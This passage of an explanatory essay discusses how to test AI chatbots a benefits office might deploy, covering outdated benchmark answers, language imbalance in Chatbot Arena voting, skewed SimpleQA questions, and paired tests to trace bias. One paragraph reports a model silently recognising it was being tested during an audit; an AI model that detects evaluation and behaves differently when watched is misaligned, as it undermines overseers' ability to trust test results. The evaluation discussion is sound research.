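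The benefits office could easily make this mistake. Suppose its test has 100 questions, ten of them about rates that have since risen, and nobody has updated the answers. A chatbot that answered every question correctly would score 90, while one that used the old rates could score 100, so the office would choose the outdated one.

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examines whose questions and knowledge the tests represent. The researchers sampled 600 conversations from a public collection linked to Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the sampled conversations, while an estimated 25.9% of internet users use English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The collection doesn't contain the votes behind the current ranking, so today's voters may be a different mix.

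Such an imbalance can change which model wins. Suppose 60% of English-speaking voters prefer model A to model B, but 30% of other voters do. A wins with about 53% of the vote if English speakers cast 76.3% of the votes, but loses with about 38% if they cast 25.9%. Collecting more votes from the same people would not correct this, just as collecting more posts from Alderton would not show how many residents rent.

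Zahra and colleagues also examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. They found 117 about when Colombian towns were founded, and traced them all to one contributor. Training a model on a list of those dates could raise its score by up to 2.7 points. Without the questions about Colombia, only 5.4% of the benchmark concerned countries in the Global South. These counts are stronger evidence than the paper's overall ratings of cultural bias, because two people who scored a sample of questions agreed less often than chance on two of the six criteria, even after discussing their disagreements.

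Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Zahra and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of this in 7.6% of turns in an automated audit, without mentioning it in its answers. That doesn't show that this recognition made the model behave better. But thousands of nearly identical claims with different names look like a test, so the office should also compare the answers the chatbot gives to real claimants.

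### From a fault to its cause

Researchers can use a well-designed test to establish that a model has a fault without seeing its training data, but finding the cause is harder. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training led newer models to stop favouring white names. However, the newer models also differ from GPT-3.5-turbo in their pretraining data and design, and the study included only one model from 2023. To test their explanation, the researchers would have to compare the same model before and after post-training.

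Low selection rates in New York's audits are just as hard to explain. They could come from the tool's training data, the score an employer requires, or differences in the applicants' qualifications. A paired test could help rule out the last explanation because it compares two applicants with the same qualifications.

The benefits office can narrow down the causes of its chatbot's faults because it has both the ready-made model and the version trained on its files. It could submit the same pairs of claims to each. If only the version trained on its files asks people with foreign names for extra proof, those files are probably responsible. If both do, the bias probably came with the model it bought. For an outdated carer's rate, the office could ask the question with retrieval switched off and see whether the answer changes. None of these tests requires access to the supplier's training data,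 but someone would still have to read the case notes to find which ones led the chatbot to ask for extra proof.

The remedy doesn't always depend on the cause. The office could remove names from claims before the chatbot sees them, whether the bias came from the supplier or the caseworkers, although other clues might still identify foreign claimants. But a high error rate for farm workers doesn't show whether the office needs more rural cases or a better form. After any change, the office should repeat the test with new claims, because the change may fix the examples that revealed the fault but not similar cases.
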